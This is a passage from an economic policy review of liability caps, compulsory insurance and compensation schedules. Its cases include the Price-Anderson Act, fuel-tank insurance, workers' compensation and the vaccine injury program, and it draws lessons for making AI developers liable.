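*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) is the main challenge to Ringleb and Wiggins. It compared accidental pollution releases across US states as they adopted strict liability for toxic sites. It found that small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, but that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Ringleb and Wiggins studied an earlier period and a different kind of harm, so this doesn't refute their result, but it suggests that hazardous work can shift to existing small firms, which a count of new firms would miss.

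Alberini and Austin also found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases overall. This result depends on accounting for states having chosen their own laws, perhaps because some had worse pollution to begin with. If it is right, moving work to firms that can't pay weakened the effect of liability without cancelling it. In theory, such moves could also outweigh the benefits of liability. *The Judgement Proof Opportunity*, a theoretical paper on how industries reorganize in response to liability, shows that liability is guaranteed to improve welfare only if economies of scale in preventing accidents meet a certain condition. Splitting up an industry does more damage if large firms are much better at preventing accidents than small ones.

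### Private insurance for underground fuel tanks

In the 1980s, US gas stations stored fuel in underground steel tanks that rusted. A leak could contaminate drinking water and cost more to clean up than a small station would ever earn. Federal rules issued in 1988 therefore required tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak, from either a private insurer or a fund run by their state.

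Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds, which charged the same price for a new fiberglass tank as for a rusty steel one. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to keep its fund going. Michigan closed its fund, and owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in Michigan with leaks in nearby states that kept their funds. The share of Michigan tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to those states. They estimated that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in clean-up costs at $125,000 per leak.

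Private insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak. The headline figure includes both replacements, which are a change in care, and closures without replacement, which are a reduction in activity.

Risky owners are unlikely to have chosen different coverage from safe ones, which is a common problem in studies of insurance. Any owner who could use a subsidized state fund did so, and in Michigan no owner could after the fund closed. A greater concern is that Michigan expected a larger clean-up problem than other states. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that a coming decline in leaks was not the reason the state switched to private insurance. But federal rules required owners in every state to protect old tanks from corrosion by the end of 1998, and a state with more bad tanks might have improved more as the deadline approached.

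Another possibility is that owners with private insurance hid leaks to avoid higher premiums. The penalty for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, so hiding one was a bad risk, but some owners may still have done it.

Even if the result is correct, it only compares insurance that charges for risk with insurance that doesn't, not insured stations with uninsured ones that might go bankrupt. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) comes closer to comparing insured and uninsured stations. It argues that fines after a leak do not deter small owners, who can escape them through bankruptcy, and that owners also ignore direct orders to manage the risk, whereas insurance can succeed.

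### Requiring assets or insurance

Governments can respond to judgment-proof firms by requiring them to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy liability insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that either requirement can improve firms' care and their decisions about whether to take part in a risky activity. But either can also exclude firms that ought to be allowed to operate, and insurance can make firms less careful if the insurer cannot observe what they do.

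The firm in the earlier example has $40 million in assets and is strictly liable for an accident that would do $90 million of harm. An insurer that can observe the firm's care charges a premium equal to the expected harm given that care. An insurer that can't observe it charges the same premium whatever the firm does, so a fully insured firm spends nothing on care, and the insurer sets the premium expecting this.

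| Requirement | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Cost to the firm | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1m | 5% | $3m | $5.5m |
| Full insurance, insurer can observe care | $2m | 3.3% | $5m | $5m |
| Full insurance, insurer cannot observe care | Nothing | 10% | $9m | $9m |
| Insurance only for harm above $40m, insurer cannot observe care | $1m | 5% | $5.5m | $5.5m |
| Assets of at least $90m | The firm may not operate | – | – | – |

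Full insurance works very well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the insurer can't, full insurance works very badly, and the chance of an accident doubles. Shavell's earlier article gives the example of a utility with $200 million in assets that has to buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. Without the policy, the utility might pay for extra inspections and better training to protect its assets. With the policy, it has no reason to, unless these efforts lower its premium or affect its coverage. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

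Even badly priced insurance discourages some projects that should not go ahead. A project worth $4 million to the firm is not worth its cost to society, and the firm would drop it under any of the insurance requirements in the table. But if full insurance cost $9 million, the firm would also drop a project worth $7 million that is worth doing with proper care.

Insurance that covers only the harm above the firm's own assets avoids much of this trouble. The firm still has $40 million to lose, so it takes as much care as it did without insurance, and it pays for the rest of the expected harm through the premium. This works only if the firm still has the $40 million when the accident happens. A parent company can easily defeat the arrangement by moving money out of its subsidiary, and an owner can do the same by paying the money out in dividends.

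*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists other ways insurers can keep their customers careful, including inspections, premiums based on individual risk, and refusing to cover firms that don't follow safety standards. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Fuel tanks suit this approach because an insurer can easily find out a tank's age and material. It is much harder to check how thoroughly a company trains its staff or looks for flaws in its own designs.

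A minimum asset requirement does not depend on what an insurer can observe. Any firm with $90 million in assets bears the whole loss in the example and chooses the right level of care on its own. The disadvantage is that the requirement stays the same however unlikely an accident may be. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected harm of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay the $100,000 and might be fairly careful with less than $2 million at stake.

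The case for strict requirements is stronger when care mainly limits the harm from an accident. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, adapted Shavell's model to precautions that reduce an accident's severity but not its likelihood, and found that the best policy can then be to ban judgment-proof injurers from the activity completely.

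## The liability ceiling for nuclear power

In the 1950s, US utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants because they could not get affordable insurance against an accident, as Trout recounts. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Today the Act requires plant owners to buy insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but it limits what the industry must pay. Some writers propose adapting the Act for AI, including Trout in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024).

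### How the Act divides the bill

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures. The owner of a nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site, the most that private insurers offer. If an accident does more harm than that to the public, the owners of all 95 covered reactors split the rest equally, up to $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. The insurance and the shared payments together come to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims and how to fund it.

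No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount after a very large accident could take six or seven years. In return for the ceiling, owners take on all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must waive most of their legal defenses. For severe accidents, the Act therefore works much like strict liability with a cap.

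Congress has extended the Act several times, most recently in 2024, when it allowed newly licensed reactors to join until the end of 2065. No accident has cost enough to require the shared payments. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar accident at three US reactors on one site would be $47.8 billion.

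### A small share of every accident

An operator pays the same amount into the shared layer wherever the accident happens. For an operator with one reactor, that is about 1% of the shared bill. Making its own plant safer therefore does little to reduce its expected liability, but it has a financial interest in the safety of 94 other reactors.

Suppose 95 operators own one reactor each, and every reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. After an accident at any plant, insurance pays the first $500 million and every operator pays $100 million. An operator that halves the risk at its own plant prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year but saves only $5,000 in expected payments. If all the operators halve the risk at their plants, together they prevent $47.5 million of expected harm a year and save $45.1 million in expected payments.

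| Harm from one accident | Expected harm prevented by halving the risk at one plant | Saved by that plant's operator | Expected harm prevented by halving the risk at all 95 | Saved by all operators together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $500,000 | $5,000 | $47.5m | $45.1m |
| $100 billion | $5m | $8,300 | $475m | $75m |

Operators who could act together would have nearly the right incentive to prevent the $10 billion accident, but by preventing the $100 billion accident they would jointly save only 16% of the harm, because the ceiling limits what they pay. An operator acting alone has little incentive to prevent either accident, because all the operators share the bill. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) objects to the Act on this ground, arguing that pooling gives operators no financial reason to consider hazards peculiar to their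 own plant or its location.

That goes too far, because the premium for each site does depend on the site. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells this coverage, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with government inspectors' findings. The average premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A 20% surcharge would therefore cost the operator $220,000 a year, far more than the $5,000 in the example.

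The operator would also lose its reactor. If the uninsured loss were $2 billion, halving the risk would save the operator another $100,000 a year. That is still well below the $500,000 or $5 million of public harm avoided.

Mergers strengthen the incentive, since a company with 20 of the 95 reactors pays 21% of any shared bill. By 2012, ten utilities owned more than 70% of US nuclear capacity (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). New, smaller reactors could weaken the incentive, because those below 100 megawatts are exempt from the shared payments. Their owners and other operators would have no liability for accidents at each other's reactors.

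### How operators police one another

Nuclear operators do monitor each other unusually closely for competing companies. In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, trains staff and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. One chief executive told his colleagues at the time that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

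Taylor and Wolak report that INPO's inspectors grade each plant from one to five, and that its president puts pressure on chief executives by showing them all the grades at a closed annual meeting, starting with the best. One executive called this "management by embarrassment." INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but its staff softened their criticism because executives worried about the risks of such reports. It now gives each report only to the plant's owner, and its head said in 2010 that this had made discussions more candid.

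INPO cannot close a plant, but it can put pressure on the owner in other ways. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, repeated inspections found serious problems that the owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed to fix. INPO then convened an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push out its top managers. The new managers made the changes and safety improved. Trout reports that INPO leaked damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, in what appears to be the same episode. Peer pressure probably works better when it is backed by a regulator that can revoke licenses.

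Insurance adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, requires its customers to belong to INPO and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

Shared liability probably did not bring this system about, though. Trout points out that Congress created the shared payments in 1975, but operators did not police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island. That accident cost much less than the $140 million of private insurance then available, so no other operator had to contribute. The others feared a public and political backlash that could close their own plants. The mutual insurer is also best known for covering damage to the operators' own sites, which they would want to prevent regardless of what they owed the public. Trout concludes that payments due only after an accident may be too remote to make companies cooperate.

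The industry's record improved. Plants produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. A 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which Taylor and Wolak cite, found that unplanned shutdowns became less frequent after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. The drop in shutdowns is better evidence about safety than the rise in output, because an operator can also raise output by running a plant that it ought to shut down.

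Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with much of the improvement, but they also list several other causes. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident, experienced companies took over more plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from mutual monitoring.

### What the ceiling is worth to operators

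A liability ceiling spares operators the cost of insuring against harm above it, which economists treat as an implicit subsidy. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated this subsidy from the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of coverage and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They used these figures to fit a curve for the likelihood of accidents of every size, and used the curve to calculate the expected harm above the ceiling.

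In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the ceiling was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised the ceiling to about $7 billion in 1988. In a comment on the paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $22 million estimate to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

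Heyes later warned in the magazine Regulation (2002) against relying on either estimate, including his own. Both assume that insurers know the true probability of a disaster and set their premiums accordingly, but he doubted that anyone knows that probability.

The method's result also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that does more than $160 million of harm. If accidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in harm, the expected harm between $16 billion and $160 billion is about $370,000 a year. If they instead become 32 times rarer, the expected harm is about $22,000 a year. The premium for the first $160 million of coverage gives little indication of which is right.

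Heyes may have been too pessimistic about what insurers know. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. The leading official study had estimated once in 20,000 years, and the later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure. But these figures estimate how often cores are damaged, and the subsidy depends mostly on how much harm the worst accidents would do outside the plant.

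In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the value of the liability cap at about $600,000 per reactor per year, using official accident models instead of insurance premiums. It cautioned that the estimate was not precise, but calculated that even a figure ten times larger would add only 1% to the cost of electricity from a new plant. The estimate's accuracy depends on the official accident probabilities, which have been too optimistic before.

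These estimates compare the Act with full insurance, which operators might not buy without the Act. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes a later article in which Rothwell concluded that the industry had received no direct subsidy. He argued that an ordinary company's liability ends when it goes bankrupt, and that victims can collect more under the Act than they could from a single firm.

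Rothwell's argument is stronger on compensation than on safety. Suppose an operator with one reactor has $5 billion in assets and causes a $15 billion accident. Without the Act, victims could collect the $5 billion and any insurance the operator had chosen to buy. With it, they can collect the full $15 billion, but the operator's own share is about $153 million, so it has far less to lose from an accident.

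### Whether the ceiling made plants less safe

Nobody appears to have shown that the liability ceiling weakened nuclear operators' incentives to make their plants safe. Heyes wrote in 2002 that there were "little or no hard empirical results" on the question, although he thought it followed logically that operators with less at stake would make less effort.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from a 1990s Canadian court case in which the City of Toronto and others challenged a similar liability limit. The economist Ralph Winter testified about an internal memo from Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran the reactors. He thought it showed that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation, and that it looked for cheaper alternatives to more safety spending. He concluded that the limit made an accident more likely, but said he could not estimate by how much. Such a memo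 shows that a limit could affect safety, but does not show that it did.

Severe accidents are too rare to show whether the liability ceiling makes reactors less safe. If each of 95 reactors has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the country would have one about every 105 years on average. If the ceiling doubled the risk, it would have one about every 53 years. Several decades without a severe accident would be unsurprising in either case.

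Researchers also lack a comparison group. The Act covers every commercial reactor in the country and is older than almost the whole industry, so there are no uncapped plants and hardly any data from before the cap. Congress has raised the ceiling, but it did so for all large reactors at once, in years when regulators and operators were also responding to Three Mile Island. Other countries have different limits, but they also have different reactors and regulators. Unplanned shutdowns and inspection findings are common enough to study, but a plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly could still be poorly prepared for an earthquake.

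Regulation makes any effect of the liability cap on safety harder to see, because the NRC requires many precautions that an operator might otherwise skip. Heyes pointed out that a ceiling on liability shifts responsibility for safety onto the regulator. The quality of regulation therefore matters more than it would if operators faced the full cost of an accident. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the NRC has proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, under an executive order to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. If the new rules are weaker, operators' liability will do little to make up for it.

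### An oil-spill limit that did not hold

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for an offshore well must pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill. In 2010, the Act's cap on most other damages, such as fishers' lost income, was $75 million. The cap does not protect a company that caused the spill through gross negligence or by breaking a federal safety rule.

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. Under heavy political pressure, BP agreed not to rely on the legal cap on its liability for damages and to set aside $20 billion for claims and other costs. A federal court ruled in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway. The spill eventually cost BP more than $60 billion.

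One spill can't show whether the $75 million cap made BP less careful. But a cap with these exceptions should weaken incentives less than the nuclear ceiling, which applies however careless the operator was. An oil company that cuts corners on safety risks losing its protection. The exceptions matter, however, only if the company can pay. BP could, as one of the largest companies in the world, but a small driller would have gone bankrupt long before the bill reached $60 billion.

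## Compensation tables: workplace injuries, Italian courts and vaccines

The limits on nuclear operators and oil companies can only reduce what an injurer pays. A compensation schedule fixes every payment in advance, so it reduces some payments and increases others. Suppose courts award $100,000 to a clerk who loses a hand and $500,000 to a surgeon, and the two accidents are equally common. A $250,000 cap halves the surgeon's award and doesn't change the clerk's, which lowers the average payment from $300,000 to $175,000. A table that pays $300,000 for every lost hand gives the clerk more and the surgeon less, but the average payment stays the same, and so does the injurer's expected liability.

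### What the injurer knows in advance

A table can preserve the incentive to be careful if its payments match the average harm and injurers can't tell beforehand how bad an accident would be (Shavell 2002, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*). A driver doesn't know whether a careless turn will injure a clerk or a surgeon, so paying the average loss has the same effect on how carefully they drive as paying the actual loss. More generally, precise damages can influence only injurers who know something about the harm they might cause when they choose their precautions (Kaplow and Shavell 1996, *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*).

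An AI developer may have such knowledge. Suppose a developer is strictly liable for a system that could cause one accident. Half of all such systems are mild, and their accident would do $50 million of harm. The other half are dangerous, and their accident would do $350 million. Under the compensation table, the developer always pays the average, $200 million. Spending another $3 million on safety cuts the probability of an accident from 3% to 2%.

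| What the developer knows | Expected harm prevented | Saved by the developer under the table | Worth $3m to society? | Will the developer spend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the type | $2m | $2m | No | No |
| The system is mild | $0.5m | $2m | No | No |
| The system is dangerous | $3.5m | $2m | Yes | No |

The uninformed developer makes the right decision under the table, but the developer that knows its system is dangerous does not, because it pays only for an average accident. It may also release a system that it should hold back. If the probability of an accident is 3%, it expects to pay $6 million for an expected harm of $10.5 million, so it would release a system worth $8 million to it. If the same precaution cost only $1 million, the developer of a mild system would spend too much on safety, paying $1 million to prevent $500,000 of harm.

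A flat payment also gives developers less reason to find out how dangerous their systems are. If the developer had to pay for the actual harm, a test that showed whether its system was dangerous would be worth up to $250,000 to it. Half the time, the system would turn out to be dangerous, and the developer would spend $3 million on the precaution to save $3.5 million. With a compensation table, the test is worth nothing, because the developer would skip the precaution whatever the result. Kaplow and Shavell count the incentive to learn about risks among the benefits of accurate damages. This incentive is particularly relevant to frontier developers, who can test a model before releasing it.

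A more detailed table reduces these problems. If it had one row for $50 million accidents and another for $350 million accidents, the informed developer would make the right choice in every case above. The developer would also have a reason to make an accident less severe, which a single flat payment doesn't provide. Most real tables distinguish between injuries, for example by paying more for a lost hand than for a broken leg. But writing a detailed table requires some idea of which accidents will happen, and there is little experience of severe AI accidents.

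Measuring losses accurately is also expensive. Kaplow and Shavell point out that each side in a lawsuit gains by spending money to argue over the size of the loss, and often spends more than the extra accuracy is worth to society. Shavell therefore favors simple tables for pain and suffering when those losses are likely to be small. When they are likely to be large, he thinks courts should try to measure them, especially if the victim has few other losses, as when a young child dies.

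A table with payments below the average harm weakens incentives much as a cap does. If the payment were $100 million per accident, the uninformed developer in the example would save only $1 million by taking a precaution that prevents $2 million of harm.

### Fixed benefits for injured workers

In the early twentieth century, an American worker hurt on the job usually had to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the worker could lose if they had known about the danger, if they had also been careless, or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, which required employers to pay fixed benefits for almost all workplace injuries, no matter who was at fault.

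*The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that the new system paid much more in total than the old one. New Jersey's 1911 law gave the family of a worker who died 45% of the worker's wage for up to 300 weeks. At the average national wage of $14.83 a week, the payments were worth about two and a half years' earnings. Under the old system, families who received anything got about one year's earnings on average, but many got nothing, so the expected payment was about half a year's earnings. The schedule therefore made a death roughly five times as expensive for a New Jersey employer.

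The new laws replaced at most two-thirds of lost wages, while a successful lawsuit was supposed to replace all of them. Total payments for injuries still rose by 75% to 200% because many more workers received something.

Workers' compensation gave employers more reason to prevent accidents, but workers had less to lose from one. The effect on deaths differed between industries. Fishback's earlier research compared 23 coal-mining states from 1903 to 1930 and found that workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate in the mines. James Chelius studied deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found a decline. Buffum re-examined both industries and found a 19% increase in coal deaths, but the decline in machinery deaths became smaller and statistically insignificant in some versions of his analysis.

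Fishback and Kantor suggest that the difference depends on who could prevent the accidents most cheaply. Coal miners were paid by the ton, and propping up the roof took time away from loading coal. Under the old law, a miner who took a chance and was hurt in a roof fall would probably get little or nothing. With benefits guaranteed, more miners could afford to take the risk. Employers could have hired supervisors to check the roof props constantly, but a foreman needed a whole day to visit 60 men in a mine, and paying the benefits was cheaper. A factory foreman could meet with 60 workers in about two hours, and factory owners could put guards on blades and gears.

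Fishback and Kantor offer this explanation as speculation, and they can't rule out that mines simply reported deaths more fully under the new laws. The comparison between states is also weak for the later years, because by 1921 only five states still lacked workers' compensation.

Fixing the payment amounts probably did not cause the rise in coal deaths. Before adopting workers' compensation, some states had passed employers' liability laws, which made lawsuits easier to win but did not set the amounts. Fishback found that the coal death rate was 20% higher under those laws too. Both reforms gave injured miners more money, which fits the explanation that miners took more risks when they expected better compensation.

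More recent data are more favorable to schedules. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of workers with new federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that job fatality rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Every state had a program by then, so this estimate extrapolates from differences in benefits to a world with no benefits. It also doesn't compare schedules with lawsuits, which would probably return if a state abolished its program.

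### When a schedule raises liability

A schedule can raise or lower expected liability, depending on how hard it was to win a lawsuit before. Suppose a court would award $300,000 for an injury, but only a third of victims can prove fault. The average payment is $100,000, and a table that pays every victim $150,000 raises the injurer's expected liability by half. If two-thirds of victims can prove fault, the average payment is $200,000, and the same table lowers expected liability by a quarter. If victims of AI accidents usually could not prove negligence, a table that paid them without proof of fault could give developers more reason to be careful, even if the payments were well below the harm.

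Higher benefits can also make workers less careful. Fishback and Kantor report that most modern studies find more nonfatal injuries when benefits rise, although part of the increase may come from workers claiming more often or inventing injuries. Deaths don't follow this pattern, probably because no benefit makes up for dying and because a death costs the employer much more than a minor injury. As with aircraft owners, this drawback matters for AI only where the victim could have prevented the accident.

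Workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, which gave employers another reason to care about safety. According to Econlib, an economics website, this extra pay came to about $120 billion in the United States in 1990, more than 5% of all wages. More generous benefits reduce the extra pay workers demand, so an employer's total cost of a dangerous workplace rises by less than the benefits do. When workers' compensation began, wages fell in some dangerous industries, mainly for non-union workers. Like pressure from informed customers, this wage pressure doesn't protect people who have no dealings with the company.

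### Premiums based on a firm's own accidents

Most employers buy insurance to cover workers' compensation, so it gives them an incentive to prevent injuries only if their premiums depend on their own safety records. Fishback and Kantor calculate that an insurer in New Jersey in 1911 could expect to pay $8.81 per worker per year, about 1.2% of an average worker's earnings, or $8,810 for a factory with 1,000 workers. If the premium were based on the factory's own record, cutting all accidents by a quarter would save it about $2,200 a year, or the wages of three workers, but the saving would be almost nothing if the premium were based on the industry average.

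A small firm's accident record is a poor guide to its risk of deaths. Manufacturing at the time had about two deaths and 120 short-term disabling injuries a year for every 1,000 workers. At those rates, a workshop with 20 employees would have about one death every 25 years, but two or three lesser injuries every year. An insurer could use the lesser injuries to judge the workshop's safety, but only if the same precautions prevented both kinds of accident.

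In coal mining, state funds and private insurers inspected mines or reviewed their accident records, and charged safer mines lower premiums. Employers responded by training workers and setting up first-aid teams, as Fishback and Kantor describe, but deaths still rose. Experience rating evidently changed what employers did, but not enough to offset the miners' greater risk-taking. By contrast, Viscusi and Moore found that in the 1980s the incentive from higher premiums outweighed any loss of care among workers.

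Neither result isolates the effect of experience rating, because neither comes from comparing firms whose premiums depended on their own record with similar firms whose premiums did not. Michigan's switch to private insurance for fuel tanks is better evidence that risk-based premiums can improve safety, though those premiums depended mostly on the type of tank rather than on past leaks.

### Damage tables in Italian courts

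Italian courts provide a more direct test of predictable payments because some adopted tables for noneconomic damages while others continued to decide case by case. The tables set payments by the severity of the injury and the victim's age. Unlike a cap, which affects only the largest awards, a table also makes ordinary awards easier to predict.

In *Malpractice risk and medical treatment selection*, Bertoli and Grembi (2019) compared hospitals in court districts that adopted compensation tables with hospitals in districts that did not. Using difference-in-differences on patients' records, they found that C-sections rose by 6.5 percentage points when compensation became more certain. They found no statistically significant change in the health of mothers or newborns.

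The increase in C-sections was larger among low-risk mothers, who are the least likely to need the operation. It came from lower-quality hospitals, hospitals that received more money for each C-section, and districts with inefficient courts or lower expected damages. This suggests that the tables made doctors less afraid of lawsuits, so the hospital's financial interest had more influence on their decisions. If so, the tables led to some unnecessary surgery, though the researchers detected no harm from it. The increase is consistent with the US studies in which C-sections became more common after caps or under immunity from lawsuits.

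A study of births in Piedmont between 2002 and 2009 supports this reading. During that period, the region's public hospitals moved to malpractice insurance with experience-rated premiums. *Does Experience Rating Improve Obstetric Practices?*, by Amaral-Garcia, Bertoli and Grembi, compared hospitals in court districts with and without tables. Greater liability pressure was associated with fewer C-sections, whereas C-sections rose when tables made damages more certain. The finding also suggests that experience rating can influence medical decisions when the hospital is the insured party.

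Bertoli (2014), a doctoral thesis on the same courts, describes tables as reducing defensive medicine, with an effect that depends on the size of the court's backlog. This fits the rise in C-sections only if doctors had been avoiding the operation to protect themselves, as Gruber suggested of US military doctors.

Bertoli and Grembi found in *Courts, scheduled damages, and medical malpractice insurance* that, on average, the tables had no significant effect on the number of insurers or on premiums. The number of insurers did change where courts were inefficient. A second dataset, covering 17,578 claims, indicates that the mix of claims also changed in those places, with courts deciding more of them on the merits and victims recovering less per claim. An insurer that expects a case to last many years may care as much about the court's speed as about the table.

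These studies measured births and insurance, so they can't show whether hospitals became less careful about errors in general. The tables also left economic damages to the courts. For AI, the main lesson is that making payments predictable can change behavior even when no law caps them, so evaluating a table takes more than checking whether it gets the average payment right.

### How the US vaccine program pays

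In the early 1980s, lawsuits against vaccine makers in the United States rose sharply, mostly over the whooping cough component of the DTP vaccine, which also protects against diphtheria and tetanus. Kim, Demir and colleagues report in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (2023) that lawsuits against three DTP makers increased from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984. By 1986, only two companies still made the DTP vaccine, and the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had one maker each. Congress responded that year by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program.

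According to Rizek's *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (2025), the program's table lists the injuries linked to each vaccine and the period within which symptoms must appear. If someone's injury fits the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is proof of another cause. If it doesn't fit, the person must prove that the vaccine caused it. Unlike a table of damages, this table determines who has to prove the cause, and separate rules set the amount of compensation.

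The program pays a fixed $250,000 for a death. For other injuries, it covers medical expenses and lost wages without an overall limit, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The average award between 1989 and 2009 was about $1 million, roughly four times the payment for a death.

Congress has not raised either $250,000 figure since 1986, though consumer prices have roughly tripled. The *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act*, a House bill from July 2026, would raise both to $600,000, still less than the 1986 amount adjusted for inflation. A rival Senate proposal would let people sue without going through the program first. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026) argues that this would bring back the lawsuits that once drove companies out of the industry.

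The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the MMR vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. Makers pay the tax to the government but can pass some of it on to buyers. The fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025.

The program is much cheaper to run than the lawsuits it replaced. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, cite an estimate that makers spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative costs for each dollar that reached a patient before the program. Over its first two decades, the program spent about six cents on lawyers for each dollar it paid to patients, excluding its own administrative costs.

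### Vaccine makers' incentives

About one person receives compensation for every million doses distributed, according to *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths*. If awards still averaged $1 million, injuries would cost the fund about $1 per dose, close to the tax. The tax may therefore charge the industry roughly the right amount, at least for the injuries the program recognizes. But it gives an individual maker almost no reason to make its own vaccine safer, because the maker pays the same tax however many people the vaccine injures.

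The rate of successful claims varies widely between vaccines. The *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the program, lists 8,289 successful claims for 2.7 billion doses of flu vaccine, or about three per million. For the stand-alone vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, the figure is 18 for 172 million doses, or about one per ten million. Both vaccines carry the same 75-cent tax. Some of the difference may reflect how people give the injections, which the maker can't control.

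Until 1998, the tax was closer to a risk-based premium, because each vaccine's rate reflected its estimated liability cost. The tax was $4.56 on DTP and six cents on the version without the whooping cough component. This raised the price of riskier vaccines compared with safer ones. But the tax would have rewarded a company for improving its vaccine only if Congress then lowered the rate.

The best-known evidence on safety comes from Philipson and colleagues, who argue that the program lowered prices without making vaccines less safe. The price of DTP, excluding the tax, fell by 34% after 1988, while vaccines that had drawn few lawsuits did not get cheaper, which is good evidence that liability had raised prices. To study safety, they compared reports of health problems after vaccination between 1990 and 2006. The five vaccines introduced before the program averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000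 doses, and the eight introduced afterwards averaged 9.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This comparison is weak evidence about incentives. The older and newer vaccines protect against different diseases, and technology improved in the meantime, so the newer vaccines might have been safer still if their makers had faced lawsuits. Anyone can report a problem after vaccination, and nobody checks whether the vaccine caused it. The researchers had no count of doses given, so they used the number of children of the recommended age instead. They acknowledge these weaknesses in the data but argue that the errors would matter little if they affected all the vaccines equally.

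Their stronger argument is that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires extensive testing before anyone can sell a vaccine. If the FDA demands more safety than liability would, removing liability changes prices but not safety. They cite research showing that drug companies rarely run more clinical trials than the FDA requires, even though patients can sue them. But trials are only one kind of safety spending, and companies also decide how careful to be in their factories. The state laws on frontier AI require published plans and reports, which are a much weaker check than FDA approval, so the same argument would not justify a similar exemption for AI developers.

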